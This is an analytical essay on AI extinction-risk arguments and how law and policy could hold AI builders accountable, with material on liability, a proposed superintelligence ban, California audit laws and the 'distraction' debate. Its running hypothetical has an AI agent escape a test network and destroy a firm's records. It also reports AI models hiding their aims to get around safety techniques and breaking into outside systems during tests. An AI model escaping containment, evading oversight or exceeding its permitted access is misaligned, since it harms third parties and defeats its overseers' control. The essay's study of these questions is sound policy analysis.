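In a hypothetical case, a company is about to test an AI agent that looks for security flaws. An engineer warns the manager that there is a 10% chance the agent will get out of the test network and do about $30 million of damage to other people's computers. Better isolation would cost $2 million and cut the chance to 1%. The manager goes ahead without it, and the agent gets out and wipes a shipping firm's records. Nobody at the company wanted this or told the agent to do it.

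In American law, people are negligent if they fail to take reasonable care and so cause harm of a kind they should have foreseen. One test, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent on average. Isolation would have cut the risk from 10% to 1%, which was worth $2.7 million, so skipping it to save $2 million was careless. Without the engineer's warning, a competent manager might have put the risk at 3%. Even perfect isolation would then have been worth only $900,000, and the company would probably owe the shipping firm nothing.

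Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product. Many American courts consider a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, so the warning would matter here too. But the rule covers only products a company has sold or supplied, and this agent was still in testing, like the research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. The shipping firm would have a better claim if a customer had been running the agent, though courts are still deciding when software counts as a product.

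Strict liability makes people legally responsible for harm they cause, even without proof that they were careless. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which are uncommon and remain very risky even with reasonable care. If a court put the agent test in this category, the company would owe the $30 million with or without the warning, and even if it had paid for the isolation and the harm had happened anyway.

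Under all three rules the shipping firm would sue the company, no matter how much the agent decided for itself. The agent's independence matters most in a negligence case, because the company can argue that an independent agent's actions were hard to foresee.

### Whether anyone can fairly be blamed

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this difficulty goes deeper than the choice of legal rule. In his view, people can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and know enough about how it will behave. A machine that learns keeps changing how it responds, so its makers gradually lose that knowledge and control. Matthias concluded that people must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed for what the machines do.

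This is probably the best philosophical support for the blame objection, because its premise comes from step 2 of the extinction argument. If nobody can read a system's goals in its weights, a builder can say he had no way of knowing what the system would do.

But the manager in the example knew there was a 10% chance of damage of that kind, and he had full control over whether the test began. That is enough to make him responsible, even though he could not have predicted that the agent would choose a shipping firm or how it would get in. A real gap in responsibility exists only when builders have taken reasonable care and the machine does a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect. Strict liability settles who pays in those cases without blaming anyone. It is a poor basis for sending people to prison, so the gap matters more in criminal law.

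California has already barred the simplest version of the excuse, that the AI acted autonomously. According to *New Laws 2026*, a summary of the state's recent statutes, Assembly Bill 316 stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from making this argument in civil suits over harm it caused. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

AI builders' public statements that they fear extinction may slightly help people who sue them. An executive's remark that superintelligence might kill everyone is weak evidence that he expected his company's current AI agent to erase a shipping firm's records. An internal warning about that agent would be much stronger evidence.

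### Making near misses expensive

In his 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat training and deploying the most advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, which would make builders strictly liable for the harm it causes. Strict liability alone would give them too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes, because a company could not pay for a large enough disaster and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

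Weil would charge companies for those outcomes through near misses. When a company causes a modest harm that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages, meaning money beyond what the victim lost. He would allow this even if nobody had acted maliciously or recklessly.

For example, suppose a certain kind of test carries a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The average harm is then $1 million a test, none of which the company expects to pay for. Suppose also that one test in a thousand leads to a minor break-in that costs the victim $10 million. If courts added $1 billion to the damages for each such break-in, the company would face an average extra cost of $1 million a test, and would gain by spending up to that much to remove the danger.

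The sum of $1 billion is a hundred times the victim's loss. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of even ten times the loss would seldom be constitutional, so Weil's proposal would probably need new legislation and might not survive a challenge. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, which raises the same problems as estimating p(doom).

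The method fails for extinction. Even at $1 million a life, 8.3 billion deaths come to $8.3 quadrillion. With the same odds as before, a court would have to add $8.3 trillion to the damages for each break-in, which no AI company could pay. Liability can make builders more careful about large disasters short of extinction, but anyone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% needs a rule that stops the builders beforehand.

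Contrary to what the blame objection predicts, Weil's proposal would also make a builder owe more if there were evidence that its agent had acted on its own and could easily have gone much further.

### Prison terms and a treaty

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to stop the builders before they build superintelligence. The bill they introduced on 23 September 2026 would ban it permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems.

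In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. They compare the prison terms to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Under the corporate penalty, the government could force a company to dissolve and give up its charter, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to people outside the companies, if they recklessly broke the law. In law, recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, as a manager might by continuing after a warning.

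Every penalty in Sanders and Casar's bill to ban artificial superintelligence falls on a person or a company, though the sponsors also warn about AI acting on its own. In their announcement, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar warned that superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI" could kill countless people. An earlier release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, said the aim was to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. Some builders support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

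The bill's weakness is its definitions. Under the summary's definition, a system is superintelligent if it can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", a much lower bar than outperforming the best humans at nearly all of them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill would also forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in September that current models can automate research. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the systems leading companies are building now, which seems right given that wording. Tom's Guide reports that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. That can also be true, because many chatbots are much weaker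 than the leading models.

The speed of AI research has also become harder to dismiss. Reason cites METR's estimate, published in November, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to using AI in research and development. The estimate doesn't cover tasks that are hard to specify.

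Reason also objects in principle to banning systems for what they could do instead of what they have done. But governments already ban the private development of nuclear weapons without waiting for somebody to use one. The more serious objection is that people facing 20 years in prison need to know what the law forbids. The bill defines a precursor as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, which gives engineers very little guidance on what is illegal.

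Congress is unlikely to pass the bill. Tom's Guide reports that it is still in committee, and the Los Angeles Times considers its chances slim in a Republican-controlled Congress. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Casar has already begun talking about a "skinny bill" against AI that improves itself, which he thinks might win some Republican votes.

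Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. Each government bound by the treaty would have to impose the ban on its own companies, which would answer for trying to build superintelligence even if no harm followed. A treaty could also remove Senator Cruz's excuse for American companies, that China is not pausing, but only if China signed it and inspectors could check that China was complying.

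### What critics want, and where the two lists meet

Many critics of the extinction argument start with existing law. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues want investigators to establish who at OpenAI saw the alerts and who approved the restart, and California is suing the company without any new statute on superintelligence. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, mainly requires certain developers to publish their safety frameworks, report specified critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Pinker has called for independent oversight and liability.

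In the shipping case, whistleblower protection would help the engineer if she took her warning outside the company. If agents had escaped before, the state might have learned of it from incident reports. And if the company had to name the manager who approved each dangerous test, its leaders could not say afterwards that nobody in particular had made the decision. OpenAI would have had to name a person in its sentence about workloads that "resumed".

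Proponents make many of the same demands. One critic, replying to Miotti in Persuasion, calls the fear of extinction a science fiction trope and thinks a ban would deprive people of tools against pandemics and asteroids. Yet he also thinks developing independent expertise to "monitor, test, and approve" at least the more powerful systems should be a priority, and he does not want to leave development to companies driven by profit. The department in the Sanders bill would do the same three things, as would the regulator Amodei called for in June. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a state bill on audits, quotes Amodei's essay at length. Amodei takes the Federal Aviation Administration as his model and wants the government to block or reverse the release of AI models that do not meet high safety standards.

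Senator Hawley, who is investigating OpenAI, proposed compulsory testing in a 2025 bill. Legisletter's *S. 2938* gives the penalty as at least $1 million for each day of a violation. The minimum fine for a full year would be $365 million, a small fraction of the hundreds of billions of dollars that Sanders and Casar say the companies are investing. A company that expected to gain billions by skipping a test might decide to pay the minimum fine.

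The two sides disagree about what to do when a builder has taken every precaution. The critic in Persuasion would let a system that passed its tests go ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares think no available test would show a superintelligence to be safe, so they would stop the system anyway, which makes them stricter with its builder than the critic is.

### Responses that ask little of the companies

The critics have better evidence on what governments and companies have agreed to so far. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump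 called it "morally binding". In Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, lawyers at WilmerHale say the executives endorsed a vision that favours self-regulation over government oversight.

The accord would give the shipping firm no right to sue, so the firm would have to bring its case under some other law. A company's promises might still count against it, because a court can consider whether the company fell short of standards it had publicly accepted.

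It is less clear that fear of extinction made the accord so weak. The Los Angeles Times reported a week earlier that Trump had resisted calls for more oversight, including from Amodei, Altman and Musk. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the president had set up a voluntary process in June, well before Coxon's resignation, for companies to share models with the government before release. A government that did not want binding rules would probably have avoided them whatever people said about superintelligence. The companies are easier to criticise, because some of their leaders had told the public that the danger was extreme and then signed an agreement that required very little of them.

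In early September, on the day that Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct a federal agency to publish standards for using AI agents safely, but Common Dreams notes that companies would be free to ignore them. The title puts the blame on the machine and the text requires nothing of its makers, as the blame objection would lead us to expect. But Casar also spoke of rogue AI, and his bill could put executives in prison, so talk of rogue machines evidently does not determine what a politician will demand from the people who build them.

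Calls for coordination can also leave every company blameless. An essay on Noahpinion describes AI's leaders as feeling trapped in a race, each thinking their company must win so that the safest AI prevails. Its author takes their calls for a joint slowdown as a sign of sincerity, because slowing down would cost them money. They may well be sincere, but such calls again make the race an excuse, and they let each company wait for the others to slow down.

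An agreement between companies could set out what each must do and what happens if it doesn't. Some duties don't depend on an agreement. A company that stopped training new models while its rivals continued might lose the race, but it could spend $2 million on isolating a dangerous test and hardly notice the expense. Competition can therefore explain why a company keeps building, but it is a poor explanation for ignoring a warning about a particular test. OpenAI did not need its rivals' consent to act on the alert of 27 June.

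### Whether California gave builders a shield

A law presented as oversight can also protect the companies it covers, and critics had reason to worry that California's Senate Bill 813 would do this. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* summarises an early version, under which outside organisations would certify AI systems and a certificate could give developers a legal presumption in their favour in civil suits. In the shipping case, the firm would have had to overcome that presumption to win against a certified company.

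The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September does not contain that protection. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case over harm from an AI system. A company may therefore show a court its audit, but the court can still find against the company.

The enacted law, SB 813, also requires little of developers. It does not require them to undergo an audit, even before testing an agent that breaks into computers, and failing to meet one of its standards is not enough by itself to make them liable. By contrast, a bill Newsom signed the next day requires operators of companion chatbots to get independent child safety audits, according to the WilmerHale lawyers.

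Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though it says the clause's exact meaning is unclear. An audit could also hurt a company, because a companion law, AB 1405, requires audit reports to list remedies for any deficiencies auditors find. If an auditor had recommended the isolation and the manager had ignored that recommendation too, the report would be among the shipping firm's best evidence.

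Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both laws and that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them. Supporting a voluntary audit commits a company to little, but OpenAI also asked Congress that day for mandatory national safety requirements.

Nine days later, Newsom ordered state officials and outside experts to consider stronger measures, including auditors inside AI companies, a "kill switch" that the government could verify, and wider reporting of incidents in which a company loses control of its AI. These measures make sense only if an AI system might act in ways its builders did not choose, so here a belief in machine agency led officials to consider more duties for builders.

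### The argument and the uses people make of it

The extinction argument itself does not excuse the builders. People who accept it, or something close to it, have proposed larger damages, longer prison terms and wider prohibitions than most of its critics have. The excuses come from claims people add to the argument. One is that a rival would build the machine anyway, which is not one of the six steps. Another is that nobody could have known what the machine would do, which draws on step 2 but fails whenever somebody gave a warning.

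These uses would have different consequences for the manager who ignored the engineer and for his company. Under Weil's proposal, the company would owe more than the shipping firm lost. Under ordinary negligence law, which many critics would be content to enforce, it would owe the $30 million. The manager might go to prison under the Sanders bill. The White House accord would not require any consequences for him or the company.

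Miotti's treaty also falls short on this question, because a ban on superintelligence alone would not have covered the agent in the example, which was not a superintelligence. Proponents who ask only for such a ban leave other laws and other people to deal with today's careless tests. The critics are right to press them on this, since the companies running those tests are the same ones that would have to obey the ban.

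## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms or serves the companies

People who want AI's builders to answer for what they are doing now often make two other complaints about the extinction argument. One is that fear of extinction displaces concern about present harms, such as discrimination, job losses and pollution from data centres. The other is that the warnings help the companies, as advertising, as a way to shape regulation or as cover before a share sale. The Atlantic's *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy* (2023) made both complaints within days of the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and critics have often treated them as one since. But either could be true without the other, since an academic with nothing to sell could draw attention away from present harms, and a company could profit from warnings even if they didn't have that effect.

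### Competition for laws, money and attention

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the fullest case that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. They argue that making extinction a global priority would take attention from surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and AI's effect on workers, because governments can pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and people tend to copy one another's worries. They object to ranking the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they don't want research on it to stop, because some of that research, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour, would help now.

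Some who call talk of extinction a distraction compare the risk to that of an asteroid strike. A large asteroid could wipe out humanity, but governments spend relatively little on the threat because an impact is unlikely. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it makes the argument depend on the odds. Worrying about superintelligence would be a distraction if it were as unlikely to kill everyone as an asteroid is, but neglecting it would be the bigger mistake if the risk were 10%, as many proponents believe. Calling the subject a distraction therefore assumes that the extinction argument is mostly wrong, so it can't also be a reason to reject that argument.

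Whether concern about extinction displaces other work is an empirical question. Suppose all 50 of a regulator's staff work on discrimination and fraud by AI systems. If fear of extinction persuades legislators to pay for 30 more people to inspect the most advanced models, the share of staff working on present harms falls from 100% to about 63%, but their number stays at 50. If the budget is fixed and the regulator moves 30 people to the new job, only 20 still work on present harms. Work on present harms shrinks only in the second case, so a fall in its share of attention does not by itself prove the critics right.

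The two kinds of risk also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing systems can make other threats to humanity worse. For instance, a country where disinformation has destroyed trust in officials would find it harder to contain a pandemic. But some policies that reduce one kind of risk can worsen the other. Richards and colleagues point out that restricting the open release of models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but also make AI less transparent and monopolies harder to prevent.

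### What reading about extinction does to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants saw five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated extinction-type risks, present harms and benefits.

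The extinction headlines worked as intended. They raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on ratings of present harms was less consistent:

| Study | Participants | What they rated about present harms | Change after extinction headlines | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
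| 1 (February 2024) | 3,000 in the US | AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | Yes |
| 2 (May 2024) | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Impact if they happened (1–10) | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| 2 (May 2024) | Same | Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | No |
| 3 (June 2024) | 4,800 in the US | AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.12 | No |
| 3 (June 2024) | Same | Impact if they happened (1–10) | +0.11 | No |
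| 3 (June 2024) | Same | Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.07 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look true by chance even if all were false.

Only one result suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened. In the third study, ratings on the same question rose slightly instead. Judging by the reported p-value, the true change probably lay between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a large fall among American readers looks unlikely. Half the people in the second study were British, and nobody repeated it in Britain.

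The experiments are better evidence about worry than about priorities. Participants rated each risk separately, and someone can stay just as worried about biased hiring software while spending all their spare time campaigning against superintelligence. The ten-point scale is also crude. Participants rated the impact of a catastrophe about the same as that of present harms, which suggests that their ratings barely reflected how many people each would affect. Like Hou and colleagues' experiment, each study measured effects only within a single sitting.

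*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against the claim that talk of extinction simply distracts individuals from present harms, but do not settle whether it diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Critics who worry about institutions can therefore accept the experimental findings.

### Laws, budgets and elections

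Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue in AI and Ethics that the extinction narrative already shapes policy. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning before the European Parliament. The center also helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm from their models. Bareis and colleagues also say that ties between Trump, Vice President JD Vance and several technology billionaires moved the agenda to the centre of American policy. This is less convincing, because Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and Vance has promoted a version of the claim that companies exaggerate the danger for their own benefit.

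They add that resources spent on one possible future inevitably come from another problem. Their research can't show this, because it reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and extinction. They found that almost none of the papers considered who owns the chips and data centres, or how those might limit AI. That is a fair criticism of the papers, but it isn't evidence that any regulator dropped a discrimination case to focus on extinction.

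In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an essay for AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares policy documents from before and after 2023. An American government document from 2016 and a European Commission one from 2021 listed AI's risks without mentioning the collapse of society. Von der Leyen's speech came later, and in it she also praised voluntary rules for American companies. A few months after the speech, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

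The documents show that the official idea of "AI risk" widened. They are weaker evidence that extinction talk caused the retreat on the AI Act, because ordinary lobbying and fear of falling behind America would also explain it. ChatGPT also came out in late 2022, between the two sets of documents. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly suggests that ChatGPT brought in the investment, and that the faster development then led to more fear of extinction.

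Other evidence from legislatures counts against the claim that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and in September 2026 he made audits compulsory for child safety in companion chatbots but not for the most advanced models, so the present harm got the stricter rule. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee in Britain said apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee still thought catastrophe could not be ruled out, so it considered both kinds of risk.

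Voters don't seem to have forgotten present harms either. About two months after Coxon's post, the American midterm elections produced what Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes as a Democratic wave sceptical of data centres. The article says only that AI "arguably" helped bring this about, but voters were evidently still concerned about electricity and land after an autumn of headlines about human extinction.

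One useful figure on budgets comes from Anthropic, which said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. Even if all of that work concerned extinction, the other 94% used far more of the resources that might have gone to present harms. A fuller test would follow the same regulators, charities and newspapers over several years, and count the staff, grants and articles they devoted to discrimination or job losses before and after extinction became a major subject.

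### Who counts as an expert

Critics also object to whose opinions the news treats as knowledge. In October 2026 an essay in Prospect quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who had lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". The essay argues that the press is awed by people in the industry, whether they are boosters or doomers, and ignores other voices or treats them as mere sceptics. When Hinton backed Hubinger's estimate on the BBC's Newsnight, the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." Bender wants many kinds of expertise to counter the power of the technology companies. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, thinks that building rules around "a future fantasy" would mean overlooking who holds power now.

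Bender has a good point about the range of experts. Somebody who trains models knows a lot about how they behave in tests, but an epidemiologist can better judge whether a plague could reach every village, and a political scientist whether governments would act after a near miss. But the same standard applies to present harms. An expert on language has no special authority on the labour market, and being outside the industry doesn't make anyone right about what its products will be able to do in ten years.

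### Whether fear sells AI

Bender told The Atlantic in 2023 that extinction talk "makes the product seem more powerful". An April 2026 Straits Times column, *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, gives two examples. In 2019 OpenAI said its GPT-2 model was too dangerous for general release, then later released it with little effect except to make people more curious about the company. In 2026 Anthropic said the same of its Mythos model and let only selected companies use it. The columnist noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

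Neither example is about extinction. Anthropic warned that Mythos could find unknown flaws in operating systems, and a company with software to protect might pay a great deal for that ability. The extinction argument depends on a different warning, that nobody can make a much stronger system do what its owner wants. This warning also implies that the system is powerful, but few businesses want to buy an assistant that might resist being switched off. The charge of advertising is therefore more plausible for warnings about what a model can do than for warnings that it won't obey.

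Some investors think the warnings are bad for business. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) reports that in August the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for helping to fuel a backlash against AI, particularly against data centres, and asked him to be a more positive advocate for his industry. If Baker is right, warnings about the future have increased opposition to what the industry is doing now, rather than distracting from it. Amodei denied that his messages were mostly negative and said it was more accurate to criticise AI companies for not yet delivering the benefits they promised.

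Most leaders of the biggest companies have dismissed the idea of extinction, though they would presumably talk about it if it were good advertising. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jeff Bezos said in 2018 that an AI overlord was not something to worry about, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, has compared AI to a microwave oven. A Google vice president co-wrote the Noema essay. This is evidence against an industry-wide plot, but OpenAI and Anthropic might still have gained from a dramatic message that Microsoft didn't need, because they had to attract money and engineers before they had much to sell.

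Altman's record doesn't easily fit the claim that warnings of extinction are advertising, because he became less alarmed as OpenAI became more successful. In February 2015, months before he co-founded the company, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. By November 2023, when ChatGPT was a huge success, he said he didn't think people would go extinct. He may have changed his mind, or he may have found that reassurance suited a growing business better.

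### The warning in Anthropic's prospectus

Before selling shares to the public in the United States, a company must publish a prospectus that lists the risks. Two days after Coxon resigned, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how Anthropic's lawyers would word its prospectus. Reuters saw a draft later that month. It included a warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and devoted about 80 of its 261 pages to risks and 48 to the business. SpaceX, which also owns an AI company, had devoted about 38 of 277 pages to risks.

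The final version came out on 26 October. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, adds that four of the company's models had got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The company also admitted that its models' abilities might outpace its safety measures.

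Anthropic had a legal reason to include the warning in its prospectus, so the warning need not be a confession or an advertisement. Investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, and Amodei and Hubinger had both already given their odds of disaster in public. Lawyers would have been reckless to omit the warning, so its inclusion is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders privately believe.

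A warning about extinction also does little to put investors off Anthropic in particular. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone takes 10% off the expected value of Anthropic's shares, but it takes 10% off a soap maker's too. An investor who believes the warning might decide to spend the money now, but has no reason to move it to the soap maker. Warnings about misbehaving models are more damaging to Anthropic because they don't apply to the soap maker. Trevor Noren, an investment analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), said the more immediate question was what misbehaviour would mean for the company's growth, and that small investors had "every reason" to doubt its path.

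The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus didn't ruin the sale of its shares. The shares went on sale in November for $83, above the range Anthropic had first set, and the offering and a private placement raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). This doesn't show that the warnings helped, because the prospectus also reported that revenue had grown by 1,300% in a year, which is reason enough to want the shares.

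### Rules that would hurt rivals

The charge of regulatory capture is that companies use fear to get rules that suit them. Wilcox (2026), in the opinion piece *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, points to Anthropic's campaign for limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would hold back Chinese competitors. Wilcox also accuses Anthropic of casting suspicion on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the company. Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S.* reports that the investor Michael Burry called the proposed slowdown "self-serving" because he thinks it would protect the leading companies from challengers who are catching up.

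Even a rule that treats every developer alike can have this effect. If every developer had to pay for a $5 million audit, it would cost Anthropic about 0.03% of its revenue for the first half of 2026, but it would cost a start-up with $10 million in annual revenue half of that revenue. A rule that applied only to the most expensive models would spare the start-up. Critics should therefore check which companies a proposed rule covers and whether the company asking for it would have to change anything.

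The record on that test is mixed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would have made them liable for catastrophes. Companies that wanted regulation, whether because they feared extinction or hoped to shut out rivals, might have been expected to support it. Two years later OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules, and then signed the White House accord, which is not binding. This looks more like avoiding a regulator than using fear to capture one, and the ordinary wish to be left alone is enough to explain it. The charge against Anthropic over chips is stronger, because the policy it campaigned for would clearly hurt its competitors. But a company that feared a race with China would also want that policy.

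The Atlantic suggested a subtler benefit: a company that has begged for regulation can later tell the public not to be angry with it. The government would then serve as an accountability sink, taking blame that would otherwise fall on the company. This defense would fail if someone could show that the company had lobbied against the rules when legislators offered them, which is one reason the history of SB 1047 matters.

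### What a motive can show

The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it is "demonstrably false" that warnings of extinction are a corporate publicity stunt, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He said the concerns go back decades, to before OpenAI and Anthropic existed. He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, and that many want to make a lot of money. But he thinks they are mostly frightened, and wrongly convinced that nobody can stop the race.

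Krueger is right about where the argument came from. Bostrom's 2012 paper, for instance, is older than OpenAI. But a company could still use in a sales pitch an argument that other people made in good faith, so the history doesn't settle how companies use it now.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says AI experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a survey in which over half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. If he means the AI Impacts survey, that figure holds for only one wording of the question, but most respondents were academics, which supports his point about outside experts. Alexander also points to people who lost by speaking out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though this could have cost him $2 million in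 shares.

A person's motives affect how much weight their word should carry as evidence. To use invented figures, suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the extinction argument is right. An executive who profits from warnings might be 90% likely to give one if the danger is real and 80% likely if it isn't, so his warning should raise the reader's estimate only to about 11%. A researcher who will lose money by speaking might be 30% likely to warn if the danger is real and 10% likely if it isn't, so that warning should raise the estimate to 25%. The executive's warning should lower the estimate only if he is more likely to give it when the danger isn't real, so his self-interest is a reason to ignore him but not evidence that he is wrong. Huang's reassurances should also be given little weight, since he sells the chips.

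Knowing which warnings are sincere would still help in judging how much to trust the company on other things. Sincere people tend to give the same warning even to audiences who would rather not hear it. Amodei first discussed the danger in 2013, long before he had shares to sell, and his company has now included it in a prospectus for investors. Wilcox attaches significance to reports that a communications firm was arranging interviews for Coxon, but someone who sincerely thinks everyone may die also has good reason to seek publicity.

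The companies' actions are harder to interpret. Amodei puts the chance of disaster at 10% to 25%, but his company spent 6% of its research computing on safety in that July week, and it released a new version of its Opus model ten days after he published an essay calling for a slower pace. Critics can reasonably call this hypocrisy, but someone who believed that stopping alone would achieve nothing would also act this way. Burry even interprets caution as marketing. When Altman said that safety made 2026 an "ill-advised moment" to sell OpenAI's shares, Burry replied that the delay strengthened the story of a dangerously powerful product. If both selling shares and postponing the sale count as proof that the warnings are marketing, the marketing theory no longer predicts anything.

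A better test would offer companies a strict limit that binds every company, so that none could use the race as an excuse. Companies that warn sincerely and keep building only because their rivals do should accept it, while those that warn for advantage should prefer limits that fall mainly on others. Krueger's proposal to the Canadian committee would separate the two groups quite well, because it would deny every company in the world the huge supplies of chips that the race requires, including the American companies that have asked their government to keep those chips from China.
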